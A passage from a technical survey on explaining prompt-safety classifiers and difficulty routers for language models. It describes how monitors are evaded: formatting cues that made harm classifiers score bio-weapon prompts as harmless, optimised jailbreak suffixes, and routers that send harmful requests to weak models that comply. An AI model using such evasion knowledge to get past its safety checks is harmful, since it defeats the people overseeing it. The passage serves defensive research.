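where *h* is the hidden state, *z* is the list of feature values, and σ sets negative or small values to zero. If the rows of W_enc are the three directions above and b_enc is zero, a role-play text gives −0.5, 1 and −0.5 before σ, and 0, 1 and 0 after it. Only the role-play feature is active.

If a text combines chemistry and role-play, the hidden state is (0.5, 0.87), and both features are 0.5, half their usual strength. If all three concepts occur together, their directions cancel out and the encoder detects none of them. The method therefore relies on only a few concepts being active at once.

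A second matrix rebuilds the hidden state from the features. Training adjusts both matrices so that the rebuilt version is accurate and few features are active. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used an SAE to extract interpretable features from a one-layer model. Less than eight months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted up to 34 million features from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic was selling at the time.

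Analysts, or more often another language model, label each feature after looking at the texts that activate it most. These labels can be wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a feature that identified Italian places with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic label described it as detecting the names of researchers.

### What each feature adds to the score

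A linear classifier trained on SAE features computes

score = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + b

so feature *j* contributes exactly z_j × w_j. This resembles a word-level attribution, but it divides the score among concepts and can cover meaning that no single word carries.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained such a classifier to detect malicious prompts from the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B. The SAE turned 4,096 numbers into 131,072 features, of which about 47 were active on an average token. In one example, a request about dangerous chemistry inside a role-play, the classifier estimated a 0.896 probability that the prompt was malicious. These were the five largest contributions:

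| Label of the feature | Value z | Weight w | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic role-play | 1.62 | 9.84 | 15.89 |
| Harmful AI responses | 0.77 | 17.55 | 13.44 |
| Non-English or encoded text | 6.09 | 1.77 | 10.79 |
| Jailbreaks that ask for two modes | 1.00 | 4.04 | 4.05 |
| Dangerous chemicals and explosives | 0.98 | 3.22 | 3.16 |

Most of the labels fit the prompt, but the third does not, because the prompt was in plain English. The chemistry, which makes the request dangerous, contributed only a fifth as much as the toxic role-play feature.

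The list also omits whatever lowered the score. The ten contributions that Fomin lists add up to about 60, but a probability of 0.896 corresponds to a score of only 2.2, so the other features and the constant *b* must have subtracted about 57. An analyst who sees only the list would expect a probability much closer to 1 and could not tell what nearly kept the prompt below the threshold.

*Looking Inside*, a plain-language account of the same work by Fomin's employer, Zenity Labs, suggests using such features to explain a flag to a customer without storing the conversation. It shows four of the better-fitting features and acknowledges that many features are active at once and that some are unclear or off topic.

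### Leaving out a whole dataset

Researchers usually test a classifier by cross-validation. They mix all their data, split it into perhaps five parts, and test on each part after training the classifier on the other four. Prompts from every dataset then appear in both the training and test data.

Fomin combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract secrets, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. Most of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so any cue that identifies one of these datasets also reveals the label. For example, one dataset contains only harmless business emails from Enron, so a classifier can score well on it by treating the emails' format as a sign that a prompt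 is harmless.

Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes this advantage. Fomin trained a classifier on all the datasets except one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The results below are for linear probes on the models' raw hidden states.

| Model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, whole dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
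| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For Llama, the chance that a random harmless prompt scores above a random malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points across the four models, although the rounded figures for the smallest model give 16.9.

Results differ widely between the datasets behind these averages. The Llama probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of a sample of Enron emails when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% of a similar sample when it didn't. It caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in the AdvBench collection but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench. Results also depend on the model. On a set of prompt injections in the output of software tools, accuracy was 98.9% with Llama and 0% with the smallest Qwen model.

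The gap measures more than shortcuts. Leaving out a dataset may also remove the only training examples of a certain kind of attack, and a classifier can fail on that kind without having learned any misleading cue. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, so related training data helps. But the test is too easy in another respect, because 10.5% of the prompts, all harmless, have exact copies in other datasets.

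Even under this stricter test, the probe compared well with some released guards. At LlamaGuard's false-positive rate of 3.0%, the probe caught 55.6% of jailbreaks, while LlamaGuard caught 28.9%. LlamaGuard did better on plainly harmful requests, which it was built to detect, catching 97.4% to the probe's 63.9%. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, which is closer to what a live service needs, the probe did worse than Meta's Prompt Guard 2 on jailbreaks, injections in emails and documents, and attempts to extract secrets.

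Released classifiers show the same dependence on their training data. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen prompt-injection detectors with thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless text. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in the BIPIA benchmark but 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents. PIGuard's public training data contains 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs.

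Liu also found that the form of the training text mattered more than the attacks in it. PIGuard's training data included 53 of 62 attacks from another collection, but only as short stand-alone prompts. When Liu placed all 62 in the output of a software tool, PIGuard detected 52.1% of the attacks it had been trained on and 55.8% of the others. The best detector on both agent benchmarks was trained on text that was laid out like an agent's input and did not overlap with the benchmarks' data. An operator whose classifier screens files and search results should therefore train and test it on text in that form.

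### Retention scores

Fomin trained another classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time using SAE features and 89.1% using raw hidden states, compared with about 6% for guessing. This shows that the information needed for a shortcut is available, but not that the malicious-prompt classifier uses it.

To look for that, Fomin measured how each feature's weight changes when a dataset is missing. If w_j is the weight of feature *j* after training on all the data, and w_j^(−i) is its weight after training without dataset *i*, the retention score is

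r_j = the smallest value of w_j^(−i) / w_j over all datasets *i*

If a feature's weight falls from 0.8 to 0.024 when one dataset is left out, its retention is 0.024 / 0.8 = 0.03, so nearly all of its weight depended on that dataset. Fomin found a real feature with a retention of 3%. A negative retention means that the feature's weight changed sign, so a feature that had indicated malice, for example, now indicates harmlessness.

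Fomin then multiplies each feature's contribution by its retention, which gives z_j × w_j × r_j. The table compares the feature above with a more stable one:

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Value z | 2 | 2 |
| Weight with all datasets | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Lowest weight with one dataset left out | 0.024 | 0.45 |
| Retention r | 0.03 | 0.9 |
| Contribution z × w | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Weighted contribution z × w × r | 0.048 | 0.9 |

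Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, this gives 14 shortcuts (28%) for Llama and 22 (44%) for Gemma. The share depends heavily on the cut-off. For Llama, it rises from 14% at a cut-off of 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

Eight of the 14 Llama shortcuts were active about as often on harmless prompts as on malicious ones. The other six were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts, so they looked like good evidence of malice, and only the retention score identified them as shortcuts. This split is also sensitive to the cutoff. With a ratio of 2 instead of 1.5, only one feature would be in the second group.

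A low retention score does not prove that a feature is misleading. Six of the Llama shortcuts depended on Mosscap, a collection of attempts to extract a password. Mosscap is almost the only source of such attacks in the benchmark, and all its prompts share the same system instructions. A feature that detects those instructions would lose its weight when Mosscap is left out, but so would one that detects real extraction attempts. Correlated features can also exchange weight when the training data changes, as in the attribution problem described earlier, even if both detect something real.

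Weighting by retention changed the 20 top-ranked features for 98.1% of 1,000 sampled prompts. Such changes are almost inevitable when the retention score varies so much, and Fomin left to future work the question of whether people find the new rankings more useful. The weighted contributions are also less faithful to the classifier. If feature A caused a false positive, weighting would nearly hide it. An operator debugging a classifier needs the unweighted contribution and the retention score side by side.

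### Why removing the shortcuts did not close the gap

Removing all 14 shortcut features barely lowered the average AUC on the datasets that contain both malicious and harmless prompts, from 0.867 to 0.866. Other features carried much of the same information and compensated for the loss. Fomin therefore does not claim that the identified shortcuts cause the gap.

Fomin also tried seven standard methods for making a classifier depend less on where its data came from, the first six on Llama and the last on Gemma.

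| Method | Change on left-out datasets, in points |
|---|---|
| Training against a second classifier that tries to name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Giving every dataset the same total weight | −1.0 |
| A milder version of the same weighting | −0.5 |
| Balancing the kinds of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and harmless prompts | 0.0 |
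| Removing 22 shortcut features (Gemma) | +0.7 |

None of the methods came close to closing the gap. The small gain from the first method also varied widely on individual datasets from one training run to the next.

The result for the 16 directions gives the best clue to the reason. Fomin removed them from the hidden states with a projection like the one Elazar and colleagues used on BERT. Removing 16 random directions instead changed the result by only −0.02 points on average. The harm from removing the original 16 was uneven. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on a set of email attacks but fell by 34.4 points on attacks in tool output. The 16 directions held 9.2% of the malicious-prompt classifier's weight, compared with about 0.4% (16/4,096) expected by chance. The information that identifies a dataset therefore partly overlaps with the information that identifies an attack.

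If nearly all the training prompts that contain tool output are attacks, tool output is both a dataset-specific cue and a real feature of such attacks. No projection can separate the two, but an operator could do so by adding harmless prompts with the same kind of tool output. Karne similarly had to add harmless indirect requests to teach a guard model that indirectness is not a sign of harm.

### From a dataset cue to an evasion

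Leave-one-dataset-out testing measures how a classifier performs under distribution shift, but Fomin warns that it does not measure adversarial robustness. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), for instance, a probe with an AUC of 0.933 on plain prompts blocked none of 300 prompts from an adaptive attack.

A classifier's shortcut becomes a robustness problem when an attacker finds out what it is. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic demonstrated this with classifiers for prompts related to biological weapons. They trained one classifier on SAE features and another on raw hidden states, using prompts written by a language model. One feature with a large negative weight responded to a formatting cue that had nothing to do with harm. The cue happened to be more common in the harmless training prompts, so both classifiers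 had learned to treat it as evidence that a prompt was harmless.

The researchers took 300 harmful prompts that both classifiers scored as harmful and added the cue to each in three forms. Both classifiers then scored almost all of the resulting 900 prompts as harmless. For comparison, they searched for cues in the same way using individual numbers in the raw hidden states, and the cues they found had much less effect. The SAE made the weakness easier to find, but it was just as serious in the classifier that did not use SAE features.

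Cross-validation could not have revealed this fault. When the researchers deleted the feature and retrained the classifier, it did worse on most of the synthetic test sets because they contained the same accidental pattern. An operator who relied on those sets would have rejected the repair. Deleting the feature made no difference on prompts written by people.

Operators can also use SAE features to clean their data before they train a classifier. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in 2025 while building a detector for harmful intent. One of the features that best separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones was for question marks, because the harmful prompts were all instructions and some of the harmless ones were questions. They corrected this and other differences in format, and doubt that they would have noticed the question marks using linear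 probes alone.

Ordinary probes can also find such cues. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE to examine a dataset for telling human from AI writing, and found that a feature for punctuation separated the two with an AUC of 0.82. The AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. They then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, looked at where it scored highest, and found the same cue. An SAE has the advantage of dividing the evidence into separate features, so an analyst can see several cues at once.

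### SAE features compared with raw hidden states

Using SAE features for the classification itself usually makes a classifier less accurate. Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes on 113 datasets, and those using SAE features beat the best alternative on only 2.2%. They had expected an advantage where training examples were few, unbalanced or partly mislabelled, but found none on average.

SAE probes also tended to do worse when the test data differed from the training data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but on French translations of the test texts, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not activate on the French phrase at all. A narrow feature can therefore have an accurate label and still miss the same concept in another language, which is a serious weakness in a classifier because attackers can write prompts in any language.

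Smith and colleagues got a similar result for harmful intent. Their raw probe had an AUC of 0.999 on a test set with unfamiliar prompts and two jailbreaks absent from its training data. Probes that used only a few SAE features did almost perfectly on familiar data but worse on this set. The comparison understates the SAE's contribution, because the researchers had used the SAE to clean the raw probe's training data. Fomin's lower scores show that near-perfect results on one set of new prompts may not carry over to others.

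*Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?* (Rahman, 2026) found that SAE features detected jailbreaks less well than raw hidden states on all four models tested. Using SAE features instead of hidden states lowered the AUC from 1.000 to 0.949 on the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, and from 0.867 to 0.477, slightly worse than chance, on Llama-3.1-8B.

The probable cause is that an SAE learns to rebuild the whole hidden state, regardless of which parts matter for safety. Suppose one direction in the hidden state has a variance of 9 and is irrelevant to harm, while another has a variance of 0.1 and separates harmful requests from harmless ones. An SAE that drops the second direction loses only about 1% of the total variance but all the information the classifier needs. Rahman traces the deficit to low-variance directions like this one. Anthropic's results fit this explanation,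 because a classifier trained only on the part of the hidden state that the SAE failed to rebuild did about as well as one trained on the features.

Accurate reconstruction is also weak evidence that a sparse autoencoder has found the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four designs on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three accounted for about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features.

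Some results instead favor SAE features. On datasets held out of training, Fomin found that SAE features did better on Gemma-3-27B (76.2% accuracy against 68.3%), though raw hidden states did better on Llama-3.1-8B (an AUC of 0.912 against 0.838). On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the two were close overall (81.2% for SAE features and 83.0% for raw states), but the SAE probe caught every injection in tool output, while the raw probe at the same layer caught 28.7%. At Anthropic, Bricken and colleagues tested classifiers on prompts that were encoded or translated into other languages, and SAE features reached an AUC of 0.96, against 0.90 for raw states. They had trained their SAE on extra biology text, which may have given it better features for the task.

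Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a commercial use of probes to detect personal information. The company trained the probes on synthetic messages and reports that SAE probes kept their accuracy on real customer messages much better than raw probes did. Its suggested reasons for the difference from earlier work include a larger shift between training and use, Japanese text, labels for each token, and an SAE with fewer features. Goodfire has an interest in the result because it is reporting on its own product. A fine-tuned text classifier smaller than the probed model also did as well as the probes or better.

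Gallifant, Chen and colleagues report another positive result in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, where SAE features beat hidden-state baselines on safety tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues object that those baselines used only a single token. In their own tests, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose to 19.6% when the probes could use each feature's highest value across all tokens, then fell to 8.7% when the raw probes were given a comparable way to combine tokens.

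On balance, the evidence favours raw hidden states over SAE features for deciding which prompts to flag, but there are enough exceptions that an operator should test both on the model in question. Rahman proposes flagging prompts with a raw probe and explaining the flags with SAE features. He reports that 98% of harmful prompts had a safety-related concept among their ten most active features, but this is hard to interpret without the corresponding figure for harmless prompts. A list of active features also describes the prompt without explaining why the probe flagged it.

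An analyst can link the two more closely by using the SAE to divide up the raw probe's score. If *d_j* is the direction that the SAE adds to the rebuilt hidden state for feature *j*, and *e* is the part of the hidden state that the SAE fails to rebuild, then

w · h + b = Σ z_j (w · d_j) + w · e + constant

The first term gives each feature's contribution to the score, and w · e gives the part that the features cannot explain. If w · e is large, the list of features is a poor account of the decision.

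### Concept vectors and unreadable suffixes

An analyst who already knows which concepts matter can look for their directions without an SAE. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) does this for 1,036 pairs of opposites related to AI safety, such as honesty and deception. For each pair, language models wrote 1,000 matched stories about each side. The concept vector, like Karne's harm directions, is the difference between the average hidden states for the two sides.

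The collection of about two million stories cost roughly $500. The vectors also detected their concepts in real conversations and web text, although the rarer safety behaviours had the fewest confirmed examples.

The researchers used the vectors to study jailbreaks that end in an unreadable suffix, a string of tokens that an optimisation program selects to make a chat model comply. The suffixes raised the success rate of harmful requests from 1.5% to 56.9% on Qwen3-8B, from 6.5% to 38.1% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.6% to 9.8% on Gemma-2-9B.

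In all three models, adding the suffix moved the hidden state at the end of the input away from safety concepts and towards their opposites, for example from refusing to help with biological weapons towards helping. This shift was present before the models began to answer.

The labels should be read with some caution because the researchers chose all 1,036 pairs for their relevance to AI safety, so the largest shifts were likely to have safety-related labels. In Llama, the top ten also included shifts from inclusive to exclusive design and from guilt to innocence, which have no obvious connection with the attack. The researchers acknowledge that a strong reading may come from a related direction.

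They then tested whether these directions affect behaviour by adding a concept vector, pointed back towards the safe side, to the hidden state at the end of the input. They did this with each of the five concepts that had shifted most, and with random directions for comparison. An automated grader scored the answers from 0 to 1 for harmfulness.

| Model | Suffix, no change | Safety concepts added | Random directions added |
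|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.527 | 0.079 | 0.377 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.340 | 0.201 | 0.332 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.101 | 0.091 | 0.103 |

The effect was large on Qwen, smaller on Llama and almost absent on Gemma, where the attack had rarely worked. Random directions also lowered the score considerably on Qwen, so about a third of the reduction there may come simply from disturbing a finely tuned attack.

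The models still answered ordinary requests, refusing at most 0.6% of them. But that test used everyday instructions, not the harmless but alarming requests that cause most false positives in harm probes. The attack program also optimised its suffixes against the unmodified models, so the results do not show how well the method would resist an adaptive attacker who optimised against the modified ones.

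## What routers that judge difficulty respond to

Difficulty routers can also rely on shortcuts such as a request's subject and format, which are much easier to detect than its difficulty. Researchers can test for this without access to a router's weights by sending it easy questions on different subjects and recording which model it chooses.

### Choosing between models

A difficulty router is a function from a query *q* to one of several models. For each model *m*, it predicts p̂ₘ(q), the probability of a correct answer, and then chooses the model with the highest value of

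(1 − λ) p̂ₘ(q) − λ cₘ(q)

where cₘ(q) is the cost of the answer on a scale from 0 to 1. This is the form used by Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *The Routing Plateau*. The operator sets λ. At 0 only accuracy counts, and at 1 only cost. Suppose λ is 0.2, a strong model costs 1 and a cheap one costs 0.1:

| Query | Predicted accuracy, strong | Predicted accuracy, cheap | Value, strong | Value, cheap |
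|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Hard | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.22 |

The router sends the easy query to the cheap model and the hard one to the strong model because the gap between the two predictions is 0.05 for the easy query and 0.50 for the hard one. A router that used only the subject to predict this gap would predict the same gap for every arithmetic question.

Some routers learn from response scores, which developers collect by running every model on thousands of queries with known answers and recording which models get each one right. Others learn from human preferences. RouteLLM is a public set of routers that choose between a strong and a weak model. They learned from about 80,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers, along with 120,000 comparisons that GPT-4 judged. They estimate the probability that the strong model's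 answer would win, and use the strong model if that probability reaches a threshold.

### Subject instead of difficulty

Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, sorted test questions by subject and included easy ones that a weak model could answer as well as a strong one. A router that judged difficulty would send nearly all the easy questions to the weak model. The table shows the share of questions in each subject that each router sent to the strong model. The arithmetic, coding and translation questions are the easy ones.

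| Router | One-step arithmetic | Coding | Translation | Writing | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouteLLM, matrix factorisation | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 20% | 4% |
| RouteLLM, BERT | 98% | 100% | 93.8% | 45% | 8% |
| RouteLLM, fine-tuned Llama | 100% | 100% | 97.9% | 55% | 48% |
| Amazon Bedrock, Llama models | 70% | 24% | 65.3% | 75% | 69.3% |
| Amazon Bedrock, Claude models | 64% | 7% | 79.5% | 70% | 10% |

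The first two routers sent almost every arithmetic problem to the strong model, but fewer than half of the writing tasks. The commercial routers on Amazon Bedrock sent fewer easy coding problems to the strong model, but still sent it about two-thirds of the arithmetic problems.

The researchers also added mathematical or programming keywords to requests on other subjects, such as writing and role-play, which had gone to the weak model. On average, 98% of the decisions flipped. This is stronger evidence than the table, because the keywords changed each request's apparent subject and left the rest of it the same.

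If a router's score depends mainly on the subject, easy and hard maths questions get similar scores, and no threshold can separate them. When one router's threshold was raised from 0.6 to 0.8, the share of maths questions it sent to the strong model fell from 100% to 0%, and requests on other subjects moved to the weak model too.

For harmful requests, the choice of model affects safety as well as cost. In that test, the weak model, Mistral-7B, complied with all 50 harmful requests, while the strong model, GPT-4o, refused all of them when they were undisguised. The matrix factorisation router sent 48 of the 50 to Mistral-7B. A fallback also sends harmful requests to a weaker model, but there the operator picks one that is less able to help with them. A model chosen because it is cheap may be capable enough to help someone do harm and have too little safety training to refuse.

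Kassem and colleagues suspect that the training data caused this, because 45 of those 48 requests closely resembled training examples. But their account of how those examples were labelled is inconsistent, so the cause remains uncertain. One possible cause is that strong models lost votes whenever they refused a request that a weak model answered.

### Evidence from newer routers

These figures are a poor guide to current products. GPT-4o came out in 2024 and Mistral-7B in 2023, and the arithmetic and harmful sets contain only 50 prompts each. Newer evaluations cover more routers but mostly measure accuracy and cost on ordinary benchmarks.

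*RouterArena* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 routers, including GPT-5's built-in router, on 8,400 questions. It measured each question's difficulty by how many of 42 models answered it correctly. The routers from OpenAI, Microsoft's Azure and the company Not Diamond spent significantly more on hard questions than on easy ones, which suggests that they respond to difficulty to some extent. But a model may also write longer answers to hard questions, which would raise the cost without any change in routing. Other routers spent almost the same on both. Most were about as accurate as the strongest model available to them and cost about as much, so they missed chances to use a cheaper one. However, two routers saved about 35% of the cost while losing less than 2% of the accuracy.

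*The Routing Plateau*, a later paper by the same Rice University group, tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The five best methods differed by only 0.22 percentage points on average. Even the best router was 10.6 to 29.4 points less accurate than an oracle, an imaginary router that always picks a model that answers correctly if there is one. On hard queries, which only a few models answered correctly, the routers chose models in much the same proportions as on all queries and strongly favoured the model that was best overall. These queries made up 8.5% to 43% of each benchmark but accounted for 53% to 81% of the gap with the oracle. Lu and colleagues conclude that routers mainly learn which models are good on average. Giving eight of the routers over ten times as much training data, a larger encoder and fine-tuning raised accuracy by only 1.24 points.

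Leading routers with nearly the same accuracy disagreed on up to 70% of queries, because each got some right that the other got wrong. An explanation of one router's choices is therefore a poor guide to another's.

Some trained routers hardly respond to the query. Those in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) nearly always made the most common choice, and their accuracy stayed at 79.3% whichever input features the researchers removed. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) reports similar behavior in a router meant to choose the model least likely to give a harmful answer. On categories of harm missing from its training data, the router sent every request to one fixed model in 82% to 91% of tests. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) reports that several recent routers, including widely deployed commercial ones, do not reliably beat a simple baseline. Before explaining a router's choices,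 an analyst should check that they vary with the query.

### Replacing the encoder with 128 text patterns

Most routers first use a neural encoder to turn the query into a vector. In *Routing Without Embeddings*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that increasing the encoder's size from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters barely changed average accuracy, which stayed between 76.31% and 76.52%. They therefore looked for the properties of a query that routers use, and asked whether a program could read them directly from the text.

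Their router, RegexRoute, uses regular expressions, which are patterns that a program can match against text without a neural network. One pattern matches any digit. In "Add 17 and 8." it finds 1, 7 and 8, so this feature has the value 3. The researchers built the patterns in four steps:

1. They ran a small language model, Gemma-2-2B, and its SAE on about 13,400 documents of web text, mathematics, code and dialogue, and recorded how active each of the 16,384 SAE features was in each document.
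2. They sorted the features into 128 families according to how strongly their activity was correlated across documents. The median family had 115 members.
3. For each family, Claude Opus 5 read the features' labels and the tokens associated with them, and wrote three patterns. Its instructions ruled out topic words and allowed only matters of form, such as punctuation, capitals, digits, layout and programming keywords.
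4. A program scored how closely each pattern followed the family's activity. Claude saw the scores and wrote three more patterns, and the program kept the best of the six.

The score in the last step is Kendall's τ. Ignoring ties, it is the share of document pairs that the pattern and the family rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average was 0.47 on documents not used for fitting, so the pattern and the family ranked about 74% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% for guessing. The patterns therefore only loosely imitate the SAE features, and a feature's label may not fit the pattern that replaced it.

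To build the router, the researchers trained a large set of decision trees to predict each model's score from the 128 numbers. Neither Gemma nor the SAE runs when a query arrives. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks, before and after another model reworded the queries in four ways. It also gives the median time to choose a model on one of them.

| Input to the decision trees | Accuracy | Accuracy after rewording | Median time |
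|---|---|---|---|
| 128 patterns | 76.43% | 75.62% | 2.2 ms (CPU) |
| Llama-3.1-8B as encoder | 76.41% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B as encoder | 76.33% | 75.49% | 19.5 ms (GPU) |
| ModernBERT-large as encoder | 75.91% | 74.88% | 21.6 ms (GPU) |
| None (always the best single model) | 73.50% | – | – |

The speed advantage depends on the comparison. MiniLM-L6, a much smaller encoder, took 5.0 ms on a GPU and was 75.02% accurate. Pattern matching is also slow on long text. With a realistic mix of query lengths, the slowest 1% of RegexRoute's decisions took at least 33.6 ms, compared with 22.6 ms for Qwen.

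The SAE contributed only modestly. When Claude wrote 128 patterns without information from the SAE, accuracy was already 75.67%, more than two percentage points above always using the best single model.

### What the patterns suggest about routing

RegexRoute's near-tie with Llama-3.1-8B shows that surface form is enough to match current routers, but not that it is enough to route well. Both are only about three points better than no routing. More than half of that gain comes from one benchmark, EmbedLLM, where RegexRoute's patterns raised accuracy from 60.7% to 67.4%. On another benchmark, NineBy30k, at least one model is correct for about 83% of the queries, but RegexRoute gets only 69.0%, compared with 67.3% for the best single model.

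The researchers printed all 128 patterns, so anyone can check what the router measures. Many count capital letters, long words, brackets, mathematical symbols or indented lines. Five of the patterns are identical counts of capitalised words and three are identical counts of digits, so there are fewer than 128 distinct measurements. None measures how many steps of reasoning a question needs. But symbols and brackets help to identify mathematics and code, so even without topic words, the patterns could support the routing by subject that Kassem and colleagues found.

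They also help to identify the dataset that a query came from. Lu and colleagues found that test queries treated as similar by the trees in a RegexRoute router came from the same dataset 68% of the time, compared with 18% for random pairs. The similarity of the models' scores rose much less, from 58% for random pairs to 65%. A router with Qwen as its encoder gave almost the same results, so the dependence on source is not limited to routers that use text patterns.

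The researchers anticipated part of this problem. Each source dataset wraps its questions in a fixed template, and a router could learn which model does best on each template, which would be useless on real traffic. They removed the templates before training any router, but differences in style and layout remained. The training and test queries also come from the same datasets, so leaving out a whole dataset, as Fomin does, would better test whether the patterns work on unfamiliar queries.

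Another experiment may explain why larger encoders help so little. A small neural network trained on Qwen's vectors recovered most of the variation in the 128 pattern values (R² = 0.82, where 1 is perfect). With vectors from a model nearly 150 times larger, R² rose only to 0.85. Small encoders therefore already hold most of the surface information, although, as with any probe, this does not establish that the neural router uses it.

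### Readable features and readable decisions

The router in *LLMRank* (Agrawal and Gupta, 2025) uses features that are easier for a person to interpret, such as a query's task type, complexity and required knowledge. In the paper's one printed example, a multiple-choice question about bacteria has a complexity score of 0.40, two reasoning steps and the domain "cell biology". The router chose Mixtral, a mid-sized open model, which answered correctly.

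At its most accurate setting, LLMRank achieved 89.2% of the oracle's answer quality, only slightly more than the 85.9% achieved by always using GPT-4. But its choices cost about a third as much on the test set ($5.78 compared with $17.24). These are old models, and the researchers had discarded every prompt that no model could solve.

The named features do not fully explain LLMRank's choices, because its network also receives an ordinary text embedding and could decide from that alone. Agrawal and Gupta promise attributions showing how much each feature matters, but publish none. In their example, the written reason for choosing Mixtral is that the question requires knowledge of biology, which does not explain why the router preferred it to the ten other models. The features can also be wrong, because extracting them relies partly on another model.

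By contrast, RegexRoute's features, such as a count of digits, are exact and easy to verify but have little obvious connection with which model should answer. Its decisions are also hard to follow because it averages the predictions of 100 or 300 trees. A person could trace a single tree from the first question to the chosen model, but using only one reduced accuracy to 75.17%, losing about 40% of the router's gain over the best single model.

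### Rewording is a weak test of robustness

RegexRoute's accuracy fell by an average of 0.81 points when another model reworded the queries. Misspellings did not change its average accuracy, probably because they seldom change capitals, digits or layout, but paraphrases lowered it by 1.5 points. However, the model produced only one version of each kind, and these versions were not designed to mislead the router, unlike an adaptive attacker's queries.

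Published patterns would make such an attack easier because anyone could use them to calculate, without sending a query, how a change in a prompt's form alters all 128 features. Many such changes leave the meaning intact, but an attacker would still need to know how the trees use the features. Neural routers are vulnerable even though their features are unreadable. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *RerouteGuard* that inputs optimised against difficulty routers often change the routers' choice of model, and that in one router's hidden states these inputs lie close to genuinely complex queries.

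An operator can limit the damage from attacks on the difficulty router by putting adequate safeguards on every model in the pool, or by running a separate risk check whichever model is chosen. An attacker who fools the router then still does not reach an unprotected model.

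## Tracing how an adversarial prompt changes the decision

An adversarial prompt changes thousands of values inside a classifier, and many of them may have no effect on the score. Attributions, probes and sparse features help show what changed. To find which changes cause the wrong label, an analyst has to alter these values while the classifier runs and measure how the score changes.

### Comparing two runs that differ only in the attack

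The simplest such intervention is ablation, which switches off a component, such as an attention head or an MLP neuron, usually by replacing its output with zeros. If the score of a missed request then rises above the threshold, the component was helping to keep it down. But *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analysing models that output a score, warns that zeros may be unlike anything the rest of the network normally receives. A milder option is to replace the output with the component's average over many texts. Either replacement also disrupts any functions of the component that are unrelated to the attack.

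Activation patching is more selective because it replaces a component's output with its output on another text. Suppose a classifier with a threshold of 0 gives a harmful request a score of 2, but an attacker adds a string of tokens that lowers the score to −2. The analyst makes a comparison text by replacing the added string with random tokens of the same length, which keeps every position aligned, and checks that the score is still about 2. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) used random strings in this way to separate the effect of an adversarial suffix on a chat model from the effect of adding any text at all. The procedure, adapted from the one that Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, has four steps:

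1. Run the classifier on the comparison text and save its internal values.
2. Run it on the attacked text, but overwrite one component's output at one position with the saved value.
3. Let the later layers recompute from there, and record the score.
4. Repeat this for every component and position of interest.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) expresses the result as the share of the lost score that a patch restores:

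(patched score − attacked score) / (comparison score − attacked score)

If a patch raises the score from −2 to 1, it restores 3/4 of the loss.

The analyst should measure the score before the classifier converts it into a probability. A patch that raises the score by 2 adds 4 percentage points to the probability if the score starts at −5, but 46 if it starts at −1. A yes-or-no label is even cruder, since it hides every component that does not push the score across the threshold by itself. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of metric and how researchers construct the comparison text can each change the conclusions.

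An analyst can also patch in the opposite direction, from the attacked run into the comparison run. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions test different things. Suppose heads A and B both carry the adversarial signal. In one classifier, either head is enough to hide the request, and in another, both are needed. The table shows the score after patching only A.

| | Attacked run, with A's comparison value | Comparison run, with A's attacked value |
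|---|---|---|
| Score before patching | −2 | 2 |
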